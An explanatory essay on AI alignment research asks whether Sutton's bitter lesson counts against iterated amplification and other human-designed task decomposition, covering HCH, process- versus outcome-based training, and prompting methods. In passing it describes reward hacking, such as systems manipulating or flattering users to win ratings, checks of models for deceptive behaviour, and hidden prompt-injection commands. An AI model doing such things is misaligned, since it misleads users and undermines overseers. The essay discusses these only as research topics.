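# The bitter lesson as an argument against human-structured decomposition in AI training

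## What are the bitter lesson and iterated amplification?

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in artificial intelligence (AI) research, general methods that take advantage of growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge of a problem. The name comes from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a reward.

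Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that are too hard for a person to do or judge. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the system answer those, and the person combines the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with a slightly better system.

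Sutton wrote about what makes AI systems capable, while Christiano and colleagues wrote about how people could keep supervising systems that become more capable than they are. The two ideas conflict because in iterated amplification a human decides how to break up the problem, and Sutton advises researchers to leave out human ideas about how to solve a problem.

### Sutton's essay

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He calls this a generalisation of Moore's law, the observation that chips keep getting denser. Most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Sutton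 grants that researchers don't have to choose between knowledge and computation, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other, they grow attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton's first case is chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through enormous numbers of possible continuations on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had been pursuing methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and Sutton writes that they "were not good losers". They objected that brute force was not a general strategy, and that people didn't play chess that way anyway.

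Computer Go followed the same pattern as chess some twenty years later. Researchers had put huge effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game. Sutton judges that all of this effort proved irrelevant, or worse, once others applied search effectively at scale. The Go programs also learned by self-play, in which a program plays against itself repeatedly and uses the results to learn a value function, an estimate of how promising a position is. Learning had not played a big role in the 1997 chess program. Sutton groups learning with search because both turn extra computing power into better play.

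The speech recognition example comes from a competition that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants designed their systems around human knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unobserved states and estimate the probabilities from data. These models needed much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistical methods came to dominate all of natural language processing. Deep learning went further in the same direction, using less human knowledge, more computation and very large training sets.

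Early computer vision researchers treated seeing as a search for edges, for generalized cylinders (simple solids used as building blocks for shapes), or for SIFT features, a hand-designed description of distinctive points in an image. Sutton writes that the field has discarded these approaches. Modern neural networks keep only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every place in the image, and certain kinds of invariance, and they perform much better. But convolution is itself human knowledge about images, since it encodes the fact that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. The winning method in Sutton's own example therefore still has some human structure, though of a very general kind, and he gives no rule for how much is too much.

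From the cases Sutton draws a pattern in four parts:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run it reaches a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation by search and learning.

The lesson is bitter for researchers because they see a method they dislike defeat the one they favoured. Sutton also says that building in human knowledge helps in the short term, which makes the lesson hard to test. Someone who compares two methods at one moment, on one budget of computation, may find the knowledge-based one ahead, as Sutton would expect. A test of his claim has to measure how the gap between the methods changes as computation grows.

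Sutton identifies search and learning as the two families of methods that seem to scale without limit. Search means generating and examining many possibilities, and learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience. He therefore argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries in order to program them in, because the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. They should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity. He wants systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

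### How strong a claim it is

Sutton's essay generalises from the history of four fields that he chose. It contains no proof, experiment or model of how performance depends on computation. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would still hold once human-level AI arrived, when millions of automated researchers might hand-craft solutions and their number would grow as fast as computing power. Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and added that it need not apply to the next 70 years.

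He stood by the bitter lesson for the period it covers. AI researchers once called general methods such as search and learning "weak" because they did not draw on human knowledge, and called methods that did "strong". He told Patel that the weak methods "have just totally won".

Even Sutton can find it hard to place a method in one camp or the other. Many people cite his essay to justify large language models, which learn to predict text from much of the written internet. Sutton told Patel that it is "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson at all. They use massive computation and will scale until the supply of text runs out, but they also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and he would count that as another instance of the pattern. Patel asked why developers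 couldn't start from human knowledge and add the scalable methods later. Sutton replied that in principle they always could and that nothing makes it bad, but that in practice it had always turned out badly. He speculated that this happens because people get psychologically locked into the knowledge approach.

The bitter lesson is about where a system's knowledge comes from, and it doesn't settle how narrow the system's task should be. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of protein folding, where developers need to know less about proteins as computation grows, but the system still gains from concentrating on proteins. The paper presents the lesson only as an observation about what "tends" to happen.

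### Iterated amplification, step by step

Iterated amplification uses a human expert H to train a machine-learning model X, which answers questions in the 2018 version. H answers questions with help from several copies of X, and X learns to imitate the resulting answers. If H worked without the copies, X would learn only what H can manage alone. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of H and the copies.

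Training consists of four processes that run at the same time.

1. The system draws a question Q. H thinks of a subquestion that would help, a copy of X answers it, H reads the answer and asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds H writes down an answer A to the original question.
2. A second model, H', studies the records of these sessions and learns to predict what H does: which subquestions H asks, and how H turns the subanswers into a final answer.
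3. H' takes over H's seat. The composite Amplify^H'(X) works through a large number of questions without the human and produces pairs of questions and answers.
4. X trains on those pairs by supervised learning, which means that it learns to output A when it receives Q.

The amplification step produces a better answer by splitting the question, having copies of the model answer the parts, and combining the results. The distillation step trains X to give that answer directly. The stand-in H' is used to save human labour. Christiano and colleagues expected it to need far less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, not how to solve whole tasks.

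At the start X answers at random, so the composite is no better than H alone. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple ones for X to answer, and X learns those answers too. Throughout training the composite is, in the paper's phrase, "modestly smarter" than X on its own, and X keeps learning to match it.

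This works only if a human coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy, though the margin can be small. If ten copies together perform ten per cent better than one, the arrangement is an inefficient way to get an answer but still good enough as a source of training data.

Decomposition means dividing a task into smaller tasks whose answers combine into an answer to the whole. Iterated amplification uses it only to generate training data, with a single level of splitting in each round. X sees the question and the final answer but not the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues point out that the trained model may therefore solve the task quite differently from the human, perhaps with shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it all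 at once.

### A worked example

One toy task in the 2018 paper, small enough to follow by hand, is to find where an item lands after many applications of a permutation. A permutation s reshuffles a set of positions, sending each one to a position in the set and no two to the same one. The notation s^13(x) means the result of starting at x and applying s thirteen times.

In this task a hand-coded program played the part of H. It could look up a single application of s and always get the right answer. For longer chains it followed a halving rule:

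- for an even number of applications, s^(2k)(x) = s^k(s^k(x));
- for an odd number, s^(2k+1)(x) = s(s^k(s^k(x))).

Because 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H finds s^13(x) by asking X for s^6(x), asking X for s^6 of that result, and then looking up s once. Suppose the rule sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 8, and 8 back to 1. To find s^13(1), H asks for s^6(1), and X answers 3. H then asks for s^6(3), and X answers 5. H looks up s(5) and answers 2, which is also the result of applying the rule thirteen times by hand. The pair "s^13(1)?" and "2" goes into the training data, and X learns to produce the 2 without the intermediate questions.

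X can answer questions about s^6 because it learned them earlier in the same way. H can work out s^2 and s^3 alone, with two or three lookups. Once X has learned those, H can use it to work out s^4 through s^7, and once X has learned s^4 through s^7, H can work out s^8 through s^15. Two more doublings reach s^63, the longest chain in the task.

Distillation does the essential work here. If H split every question all the way down to single lookups, s^13 would take thirteen of them, exactly as many as the naive method. The saving appears only when X has absorbed s^6 and can answer in one go. The example also exposes a risk. If X had answered 4 to the first subquestion, H would have carried on from 4, and a wrong answer would probably have entered the training data. No answer key stood outside the loop to catch it. (The experimenters had the true answers and used them only for comparison, and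 on their five tasks X learned nearly as fast as a model that trained on those answers.)

### The limit: HCH

If X imitated the composite perfectly, it would answer a question as H would after consulting X. The X that H consults would also answer as H would after consulting X, and so on without end. Christiano named this regress HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". One can picture it as an unlimited tree of people, each of whom receives a question, passes subquestions to the people below, and sends an answer back up.

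Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the version in which X simply imitates the composite "imitative amplification" and identifies HCH as the fixed point toward which it tends. The model would reach HCH only with infinite training data, model size and training time, which is impossible, but HCH is still a useful description of the target. HCH's good and bad properties depend on who is in the tree and how they split questions.

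Either people or the model can decide how to split tasks. The permutation task used a fixed decomposition, meaning that people wrote the halving rule in advance and training didn't change it. In a learned decomposition, the model learns how to split tasks during training. H' already does this in part, since it learns to split questions by copying H. Christiano and colleagues also expected that a sophisticated enough X might take over finding useful subquestions.

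### Why anyone would train a model this way

Every training method needs a signal of how well the model is doing, and Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks a program can provide it, for example by checking who won a game of Go. For others a person can provide it, by labelling an image or judging how well a car drives. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing science or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can perform these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's performance. One could wait for results, such as several years of economic growth, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that takes years to arrive.

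In such cases, developers tend to use a proxy, something measurable that correlates with what they want. This causes trouble when a powerful system optimises the proxy hard. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using users' reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

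Their example of a task for amplification is choosing between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model could imitate human judgments of such designs, but those may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from the long-run health of real transit systems, but each new data point would take ten years to collect. With amplification, H asks copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness and costs and to look for risks. Each of these questions splits further. The question of cost, for example, splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and then into how to trade off costs now against costs in thirty years. Combining the answers requires value judgments about whose travel counts for how much and which risks are acceptable, and the hope is that X learns those judgments along with the skill.

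So the human's role is to define the goal. No external objective determines what a good answer is, so the definition comes from how H splits questions and weighs the replies. Christiano and colleagues name this as the main difference between their method and expert iteration, the family of algorithms that includes AlphaGo Zero. They also say that if people had an external measure of quality for transit designs, they wouldn't need a human to propose a decomposition and could let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best.

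### Training on outcomes and training on process

These ideas involve a distinction between outcome-based training, which supervises only the final result, and process-based training, which supervises each step leading to it. People were already discussing this distinction in blog posts and informal conversation when *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches experimentally.

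Uesato and colleagues worked with school mathematics problems, where a model writes out several lines of working and then a number. An outcome-based trainer compares the number with the answer key, which a computer can do instantly. A process-based trainer needs someone to read the working. Human annotators read the model's solution and marked the first line with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a step the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Lines before the mistake counted as correct, and the rest as incorrect. A model can reach the right number through faulty working, and so pass the outcome test but fail the process test.

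The same choice arises outside arithmetic. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research non-profit Ought, compares two designs for a system that advises on business decisions. An outcome-based adviser trains on business returns and learns which actions look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining them. A mixed design would follow the process-based one but let a black-box predictor of returns choose among actions that look equally good beforehand. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect most real systems to fall between the two.

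A system can have visible steps without being process-based. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But as Ought explains, its developers trained all the components together to maximise reward, so this component need not represent anything a person could interpret. The same applies to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so the training signal depends mostly on the final answer rather than the steps.

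Uesato and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using outcome-based training for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success and process-based training for the rest. Process-based training requires people to understand the work. For example, a developer using outcome-based training to improve the layout of a computer chip needs only to measure power consumption, area and similar properties, while process-based training requires someone who knows how to design chips. Uesato and colleagues name amplification as one way to raise human understanding to the level a task requires.

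Iterated amplification counts as process-based supervision, although its distillation step looks outcome-based because X trains only on final answers. Those answers count as good because a human, or a model of one, reached them by steps the human thought sensible, not because anyone checked them against the world. The two ideas also share a source. According to *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision*, Holden Karnofsky, who discussed process-based supervision as a way to align advanced AI, says he got the idea mainly from Christiano, who also proposed iterated amplification.

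### Two kinds of competitiveness

A safe training method does little good if it is too expensive to use or produces a system too weak for anyone to want. Hubinger calls these two concerns training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a developer with a reasonable lead over its rivals could adopt it without losing that lead. It is performance competitive if the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI, such as filling the jobs for which they would otherwise buy a different system. A method can meet only one of these criteria, since it might be cheap but produce a mediocre system, or produce an excellent system but cost more to train than any company would pay.

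Hubinger asks both questions alongside two about safety: whether the training objective is one people would want a system to pursue, and whether training produces a system that pursues it. He notes that doing nothing is perfectly safe in the sense that it causes no catastrophe, but useless as a proposal because it doesn't change what other developers would do anyway.

The competitiveness penalty is the extra compute, extra time or lost performance that results from using a safer method instead of the best unrestricted one. For example, amplification had a training penalty in the 2018 toy tasks, where it used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning, mostly because the system had to generate its own training answers. A performance penalty would mean that the finished model could not do some things that a model trained with the best unrestricted method could.

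For imitative amplification, Hubinger thinks training competitiveness depends on whether imitating people provides a rich enough signal for a model to learn efficiently. He considers this likely for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making and unlikely for fine motor control. Performance competitiveness depends on how capable HCH is, since the model is trained to approach this tree of people passing questions to one another. If the hardest problems take flashes of intuition that the tree can't reproduce, the model will fall short however well its developers train it. If people can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones, the model should be able to keep up. Hubinger adds that this only needs to be true of the sort of person who would supply the training data, not of an arbitrary person without training.

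## How does the bitter lesson become an argument against human decomposition?

Sutton's essay doesn't mention iterated amplification, and Christiano and colleagues published their paper a few months before it. Anyone who wants to use the lesson against amplification has to supply the steps in between. Written out, the argument looks like this:

1. In the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that build in human knowledge of how to solve a problem.
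2. Iterated amplification builds in such knowledge, because a person, or a model that imitates one, decides how to split each question and how to combine the answers.
3. For the same tasks, developers could use a general method that exploits growing computation, namely end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once so that its final results improve.
4. Therefore, with enough computation, end-to-end training will produce more capable systems than iterated amplification.
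5. Developers have to choose between the two methods, and they won't accept a large competitiveness penalty for a safer one.
6. Therefore, developers won't train their most capable systems by iterated amplification.

Steps 4 and 6 are conclusions, so a critic has to reject one of the four premises. The main disputes correspond to the steps as follows.

| Step | What people dispute |
|---|---|
| 1. General methods win | Whether the pattern continued after 2019, when language models began to reason at length |
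| 2. Amplification builds in human knowledge | Whether amplification also gains from extra computation, and whether a model can learn to split tasks for itself |
| 3. End-to-end training can do the same tasks | Whether the lesson covers oversight as well as capability, and whether learned overseers beat human-structured ones |
| 4. End-to-end training will pull ahead | How models have done when developers trained them on human-designed decompositions |
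| 5. Developers must choose and won't pay | Whether the penalty grows or shrinks with scale, and whether developers can combine the two methods |

The conclusion is a prediction about developers, so someone could accept all six steps and still think that amplification would be the safest way to train an advanced system. That person would see the conclusion as bad news and might try to change step 5, since a law or an agreement between companies could alter what developers are willing to give up.

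Step 1 rests on Sutton's history, but there is also a more abstract argument for it. A large enough neural network can represent any particular way of splitting a problem, so ideal end-to-end training would find the best one, whether or not it is the human one. A split that people impose in advance could therefore at best match what training finds. This reasoning assumes unlimited computation and perfect training. With limited computation, a network may never learn a good procedure that it could represent, and a sensible human split can narrow the search enough to stay ahead for a long time. The abstract argument can't be used to predict when that advantage would end. Any comparison also has to hold computation equal, because ten copies of a model working together use about ten times as much computation as one.

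Step 4 is ambiguous because amplification could lose in three ways. In the ceiling version of the argument, a tree of people who pass one another questions small enough for one person to answer can never reach some abilities. In the cost version, the tree could reach those abilities but would be too expensive. In the selection version, developers remove the human structure because the system scores better without it.

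### The ceiling version

Hubinger raised the possibility of a ceiling when he asked whether trees of people can replicate flashes of insight. They might not be able to. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for months may notice a connection that she could never have requested as a subquestion, because she wouldn't have known what to ask for. In HCH, many people share her work, each sees only a small piece, and they lose whatever they can't put into a written question or answer.

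Sutton argues that knowledge-based methods fall behind as computation grows. A ceiling of this kind would be a worse problem for amplification than any his essay describes, because a tree with a ceiling would fail even with infinite computation.

Distillation partly answers this argument. Hubinger notes that the trained model could become stronger than the composite it imitates if it compresses what the composite does, and he thinks the method needs such compression to be training competitive. Compression plausibly makes a model faster and cheaper to run, but it is less clear how it would add insights the composite lacked, since the model is trained to match the composite's answers.

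The recent behaviour of AI companies might look like evidence of a limit on how far careful reasoning can improve a language model. These models have trained on a large part of what people have written. Without such a limit, a company could have copies of a model work on harder and harder questions and train it on the results. Companies have instead relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are given for answers that a computer can check.

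Three explanations would fit this choice, and they have different consequences for amplification. First, current language models may reason too poorly to bootstrap themselves, in which case better architectures or training could still make amplification work. Second, human reasoning may be the weak point, so that HCH would have stalled even with perfect imitation, which is the ceiling version proper. Third, the limit may lie in reasoning itself, so that no reasoner can reach arbitrary ability by thinking for longer. Outcome-based training would then have an advantage because outcomes provide information from outside the reasoner.

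Reasoning alone can't answer some questions, because thought can't replace missing evidence. The atmosphere is chaotic, for example, so small errors in today's measurements grow until a long-range weather forecast is worthless, and a billion forecasters in a tree would do no better if they all started from the same measurements. But this objection applies only to a tree whose members do nothing except think. They could also order new measurements or run experiments, as other researchers do.

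It is also doubtful that companies turned away from amplification as sharply as this story suggests. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model works out an answer slowly and is then trained to reach it more quickly. The amplification and distillation steps do much the same thing. The methods differ in that reinforcement learning counts an answer as good if it passes a computer check, while amplification counts it as good if it came from a procedure that a human found sensible.

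A loop of this kind also needs good hunches about which lines of thought to pursue, since there are too many to try them all. Mathematics and programming offer many examples with checkable answers, and a model can learn such hunches from them across the range of human ability and perhaps somewhat beyond it. In fields without such examples, the loop may not have enough good hunches. The companies may simply have picked tasks whose answers are easy to check, so their choice is weak evidence for a ceiling on human decomposition in particular.

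### The cost version

The number of consultations in a full tree grows very quickly with depth. If each person asks ten subquestions and the tree extends six levels below the person at the top, one question takes 1 + 10 + 100 + ... + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 consultations. Iterated amplification avoids most of this by distilling each level before adding the next, so H consults ten copies of X instead of a tree of about a million people. A developer still has to pay for H's time and for the computation that produces the training answers.

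Some of these burdens can be reduced. Hubinger points out that the model can take the place of the human, H, on a fixed share of the questions, or more often when it is confident, and he considers the resulting procedure effectively the same.

Safety measures add further difficulties. In the full proposal that Hubinger analyses, the human-and-model composite also inspects the new model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes. If training tends to produce models that are too opaque to pass this inspection, the developer may get stuck. Hubinger also notes that a model that chooses answers for their later effects might give simpler, less useful ones, because these would make the person who consults it easier to predict.

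Observation often takes less work than reasoning, and this is probably the most general reason to expect decomposition that relies on reasoning alone to be very inefficient. A programmer can run a program in a second to find out what it does. A tree of people could trace it line by line and reach the same answer, but only after thousands of consultations.

But outcome-based training can also require a lot of data. In 2020, Hubinger thought reinforcement learning might be the less competitive method. In a complex environment that is hard to simulate, and especially in the real world, the developer has to collect new data with each new version of the model, and the model learns little from each attempt. Simple language modelling, by contrast, needs only text. He added that the comparison would not matter if reinforcement learning turned out to be necessary for anything powerful.

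The cost version of the argument depends on two prices, so its conclusion can differ from task to task. End-to-end training takes few resources when a program can check an answer in milliseconds, but a great many when the outcome is the health of a city's transit system ten years later. A developer of mathematical software and a developer of planning tools could therefore reach opposite conclusions about amplification and both be right.

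### The selection version

The selection version of the argument only requires that a structured system score worse than the same system without its structure. The structure doesn't have to limit what the system can achieve or take too many resources. Ought's 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which contains the business-adviser example, gives the clearest account of how structured systems come to score worse. Ought built process-based systems and published the post to persuade others to do the same, so it had no incentive to exaggerate the case against them.

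In Ought's account, a team starts with a meaningful decomposition in which each component has its own job. The team then adjusts all the components to improve one overall measure of success, using backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight in a network should change. The components drift away from their original jobs, and soon nobody can interpret them separately. Ought concedes that a team could "almost always do better" this way, at least on any single measure.

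A search engine can drift away from a process-based design in steps. At first, people split the question of whether a result is trustworthy into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate network to answer each. The team might then use users' ratings to set how much each answer counts. If it goes further and trains one network to return whatever users rate highly, no part of the system is trained to judge trustworthiness. A team that wants higher ratings has a reason to take each of these steps.

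Ought describes outcome-based training as an attractor, a state that developers find hard to leave once they have settled into it, and argues that process-based training could be one too. Suppose one component of a system proposes changes with reasons, and another checks the proposals for errors. If the first proposed altering some weights only because a score goes up, the second would reject the change, because the system requires every component to have a clear role that makes sense apart from the overall goal. Ought admits that this attractor looks much narrower than the other. It protects only individual systems, and it assumes a fairly sharp distinction between components that have a clear role and components that don't.

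In the comments on the post, Ivan Vendrov agreed that such a rule would keep a system process-based but asked why the people who maintain the system would adopt it, since in any real deployment they would be under strong pressure to optimise the whole for the outcome. He thought that process-based systems were more likely to win through specialisation and reuse. His example was a robotic arm. A developer could train one network to turn camera images directly into motor movements, or could connect a general vision network to a general action network through a shared way of representing objects. The second design would probably be much cheaper, because many applications could share the cost of training the general networks.

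Vendrov's robotic arm only partly supports the case for human decomposition. People choose where to separate seeing from acting, but each network may still train on outcomes, and nobody supervises the steps inside it. Vendrov wasn't sure whether a general model adapted to a narrower purpose would have the safety properties of a process-based or an outcome-based system.

He also objected on safety grounds, because it wasn't clear to him that process-based systems stay easier to understand as they become more complex. If he knew what outcome a machine-learning system had been trained for, and in what environment, he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail badly on inputs chosen by an attacker, but developers can probably generate such inputs automatically for the machine-learning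 system and so guard against them. He concluded that it might be better to use limited human supervision to specify the outcome. If he is right, developers have less reason to accept the penalty in step 5, because doing so would add little safety.

One reply to Vendrov was that a system trained only for an outcome may misbehave when conditions differ from those in training, which would worry its maintainers even if they didn't care about wider risks. This gives developers a commercial reason to keep some structure. The reason is strongest for products where a single failure is expensive, and weaker for research models whose developers mainly want high scores.

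Ought agreed with Sutton about the historical record, writing that the history of machine learning "is the bitter lesson of outcomes winning". Structured systems had lost in vision and language processing, and in 2022 nobody knew how to make them competitive on standard benchmarks. Ought still thought that process-based systems were ahead in the wider world, because most software used little machine learning, and used it for small, separate steps such as ranking or recommendation. It considered the future open, and thought it would probably be enough if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation, when AI began to transform the economy. The later success of reasoning models has made the outcome-based side look stronger than it did then.

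Ought also gave a reason for the trend unrelated to merit. It said DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their "research aesthetic" favoured training on outcomes even where it worked worse. Sutton argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into AI because they are attached to their own ideas, and Ought suspects a similar attachment among researchers who favour training on outcomes. If Ought is right, some successes of end-to-end training reflect which methods laboratories were equipped and inclined to try.

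A higher score can also come from reward hacking. A search engine that learns to flatter its users will get better ratings than one that checks whether its results are trustworthy. Developers may then drop the structure even though it served people better. The selection version is the easiest of the three to support with history because it requires only that developers follow the score, but it also gives the least evidence about whether human decomposition limits a system's actual abilities.

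### Which reading of the lesson the argument depends on

Step 1 can also be read in more than one way. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) separates a hard reading, "scale is all you need", from a soft one, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation. Anna Rogers, who studies natural language processing, doubts that many researchers in her field are committed to the hard reading. She points out that today's large language models (LLMs) still have serious faults that nobody knows how to fix. They get facts wrong, pick up misleading patterns, and don't separate their instructions from the text they are given to process, so attackers can hide commands in that text.

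On the hard reading, any human contribution beyond scale would be a waste. That would be enough to reject amplification, but it would count against end-to-end training too, because developers who train on outcomes still choose the problems and decide what to reward. Rogers mentions the view of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that the reinforcement learning that now follows a language model's initial training on text takes more knowledge engineering than the initial training does. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, quotes a similar remark by Beren Millidge. Companies have spent billions of dollars on doctors and other experts who write questions, example answers and reasoning for models to learn from, and Millidge calls this "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Expert systems were programs in which developers wrote down specialists' knowledge as explicit rules,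 and they are a standard example of what Sutton warns against.

The soft reading is more defensible, but it raises Rogers's question of whose knowledge is involved. Sutton's essay is about researchers who build their own understanding of a field into a system. Rogers's slides include a well-known joke by Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of speech recognition: "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up." Jelinek could do without the linguists' theories, but he still needed samples of human speech. Rogers thinks this leaves a giant loophole for human-created training data.

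The loophole is large because language differs from chess and Go. A game-playing program can easily generate huge numbers of games and select which positions to learn from, and the information is uniform in quality. Text has to come from people, at least originally, and its quality depends on the writer's incentives. Models can also produce text, but Rogers argues that this improves only their grasp of form, such as what a summary looks like, because the facts still have to come from people. In her view, scaling has increased the field's dependence on human knowledge. Her example is developers who select training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

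Her question raises a problem for step 2 of the argument. In the 2018 permutation task, researchers wrote the halving rule into the program, which is the practice Sutton criticises. But when H is a real person, nobody has to write a rule, because the stand-in H' learns from examples. Human knowledge then enters as training data, as it does when a language model learns from books. Ought also expected that the system could split tasks itself as it worked, since decomposition is just another subtask.

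If knowledge in the training data doesn't count against a method, then step 2 is false for amplification with a human expert. If it does count, it counts against language models too, and a reasoning model that starts from human text can't be the general method in step 3. Sutton might accept this, since he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models. But the argument would lose its most successful current example.

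A defender of the argument can avoid the dilemma by distinguishing the roles that human input plays as computation grows. A reasoning model starts from human text but then trains on whether its answers are correct, so it can abandon human methods wherever others work better. In imitative amplification, human choices set the target in every round, and more computation brings the model closer to HCH. The argument therefore depends on a narrower form of the soft reading, in which human knowledge holds a method back when it determines what the system trains toward, and much less when it only provides a starting point.

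Sutton's cases give this restricted reading little support. In chess and Go, the rules of the game define success. In speech recognition and computer vision, people define it by supplying the correct transcripts and image labels. The methods that won there discarded human ideas about how to recognise a word or an object but kept the human judgment of which word or object it was. Human splitting in amplification is a procedure for finding answers, like the hand-designed features that lost, but it also defines which answers are good, as the transcripts and labels do.

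When a task's results can be checked independently, people need decomposition only as a procedure, and the history Sutton describes counts against it. For a task such as choosing a transit system, nobody has a ready supply of correct answers that could replace decomposition. Rogers makes a similar point about language. She considers dependence on people unavoidable there because human knowledge is a large part of what the model has to capture.

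## Did outcome-trained models overtake hand-structured reasoning?

Sutton's four cases all come from before 2019. The clearest case since then is language models that solve problems in many steps. In 2022 and 2023, researchers improved these models' answers by designing the steps themselves. From late 2024, companies did better on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answer, by training models on whether their final answers were right, without specifying the steps. Designed structure still raises many systems' scores, but most of it now controls how many attempts a model makes and what information it keeps, rather than how it solves the problem.

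### Prompts that split the problem

In 2022, the usual way to get a language model to do a new task was few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt. Chain-of-thought prompting added intermediate reasoning to the examples so that the model wrote out its reasoning too, but it often failed on problems harder than the examples.

Least-to-most prompting was one response. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave the model one set of examples showing how to break a problem into easier subproblems and another showing how to solve them in order, with earlier answers available at each step. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The model first solved "think, machine" and then added the "g". On lists of twelve words, least-to-most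 prompting got 74% right, compared with 31.8% for chain-of-thought prompting and 0% for prompting with examples that had no reasoning.

The effect was larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which a system translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. In the hardest version, the test commands need longer sequences than the training commands. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 scored 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought. For least-to-most prompting, Zhou and colleagues used their own understanding of the task to write eight examples of how to split a command and fourteen that covered the meaning of the command language. An earlier model, code-davinci-001, scored 60.7% with least-to-most prompting and zero with chain-of-thought. The stronger model therefore gained more from the human split than the weaker one, the opposite of what Sutton expects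 in the long run. But two models are too few to show a trend, and the stronger one had almost no room left to improve.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) treats the split more like a computer program. One prompt, the decomposer, chooses the next subtask, and a controller passes it to a separate handler, which may be another prompt, a further decomposition or ordinary software such as a search engine. To take the first letters of "Jack Ryan", for example, one handler splits the name into words, another finds the first letter of each word, and a third joins them into "J R". A decomposer can also call itself, so the system can reverse a long list by halving it until the pieces are short enough for the model to reverse.

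People can test and repair each handler on its own, as programmers do with library functions. Khot and colleagues found that GPT-3 could not reliably pick out the letter at a given position in a word, so they split that subtask further into writing out the letters with their positions and then reading off the right one. Adding a step that corrected frequent formatting errors raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. Such repairs address a particular model's weaknesses, and a better model may not need them.

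Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, combined a human split with search. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Yao and colleagues decided that a solution would have three steps, each an equation that replaces two of the remaining numbers with one. At each step:

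1. GPT-4 proposes several equations, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10.
2. GPT-4 judges whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times.
3. The program keeps the five most promising results and continues from each.

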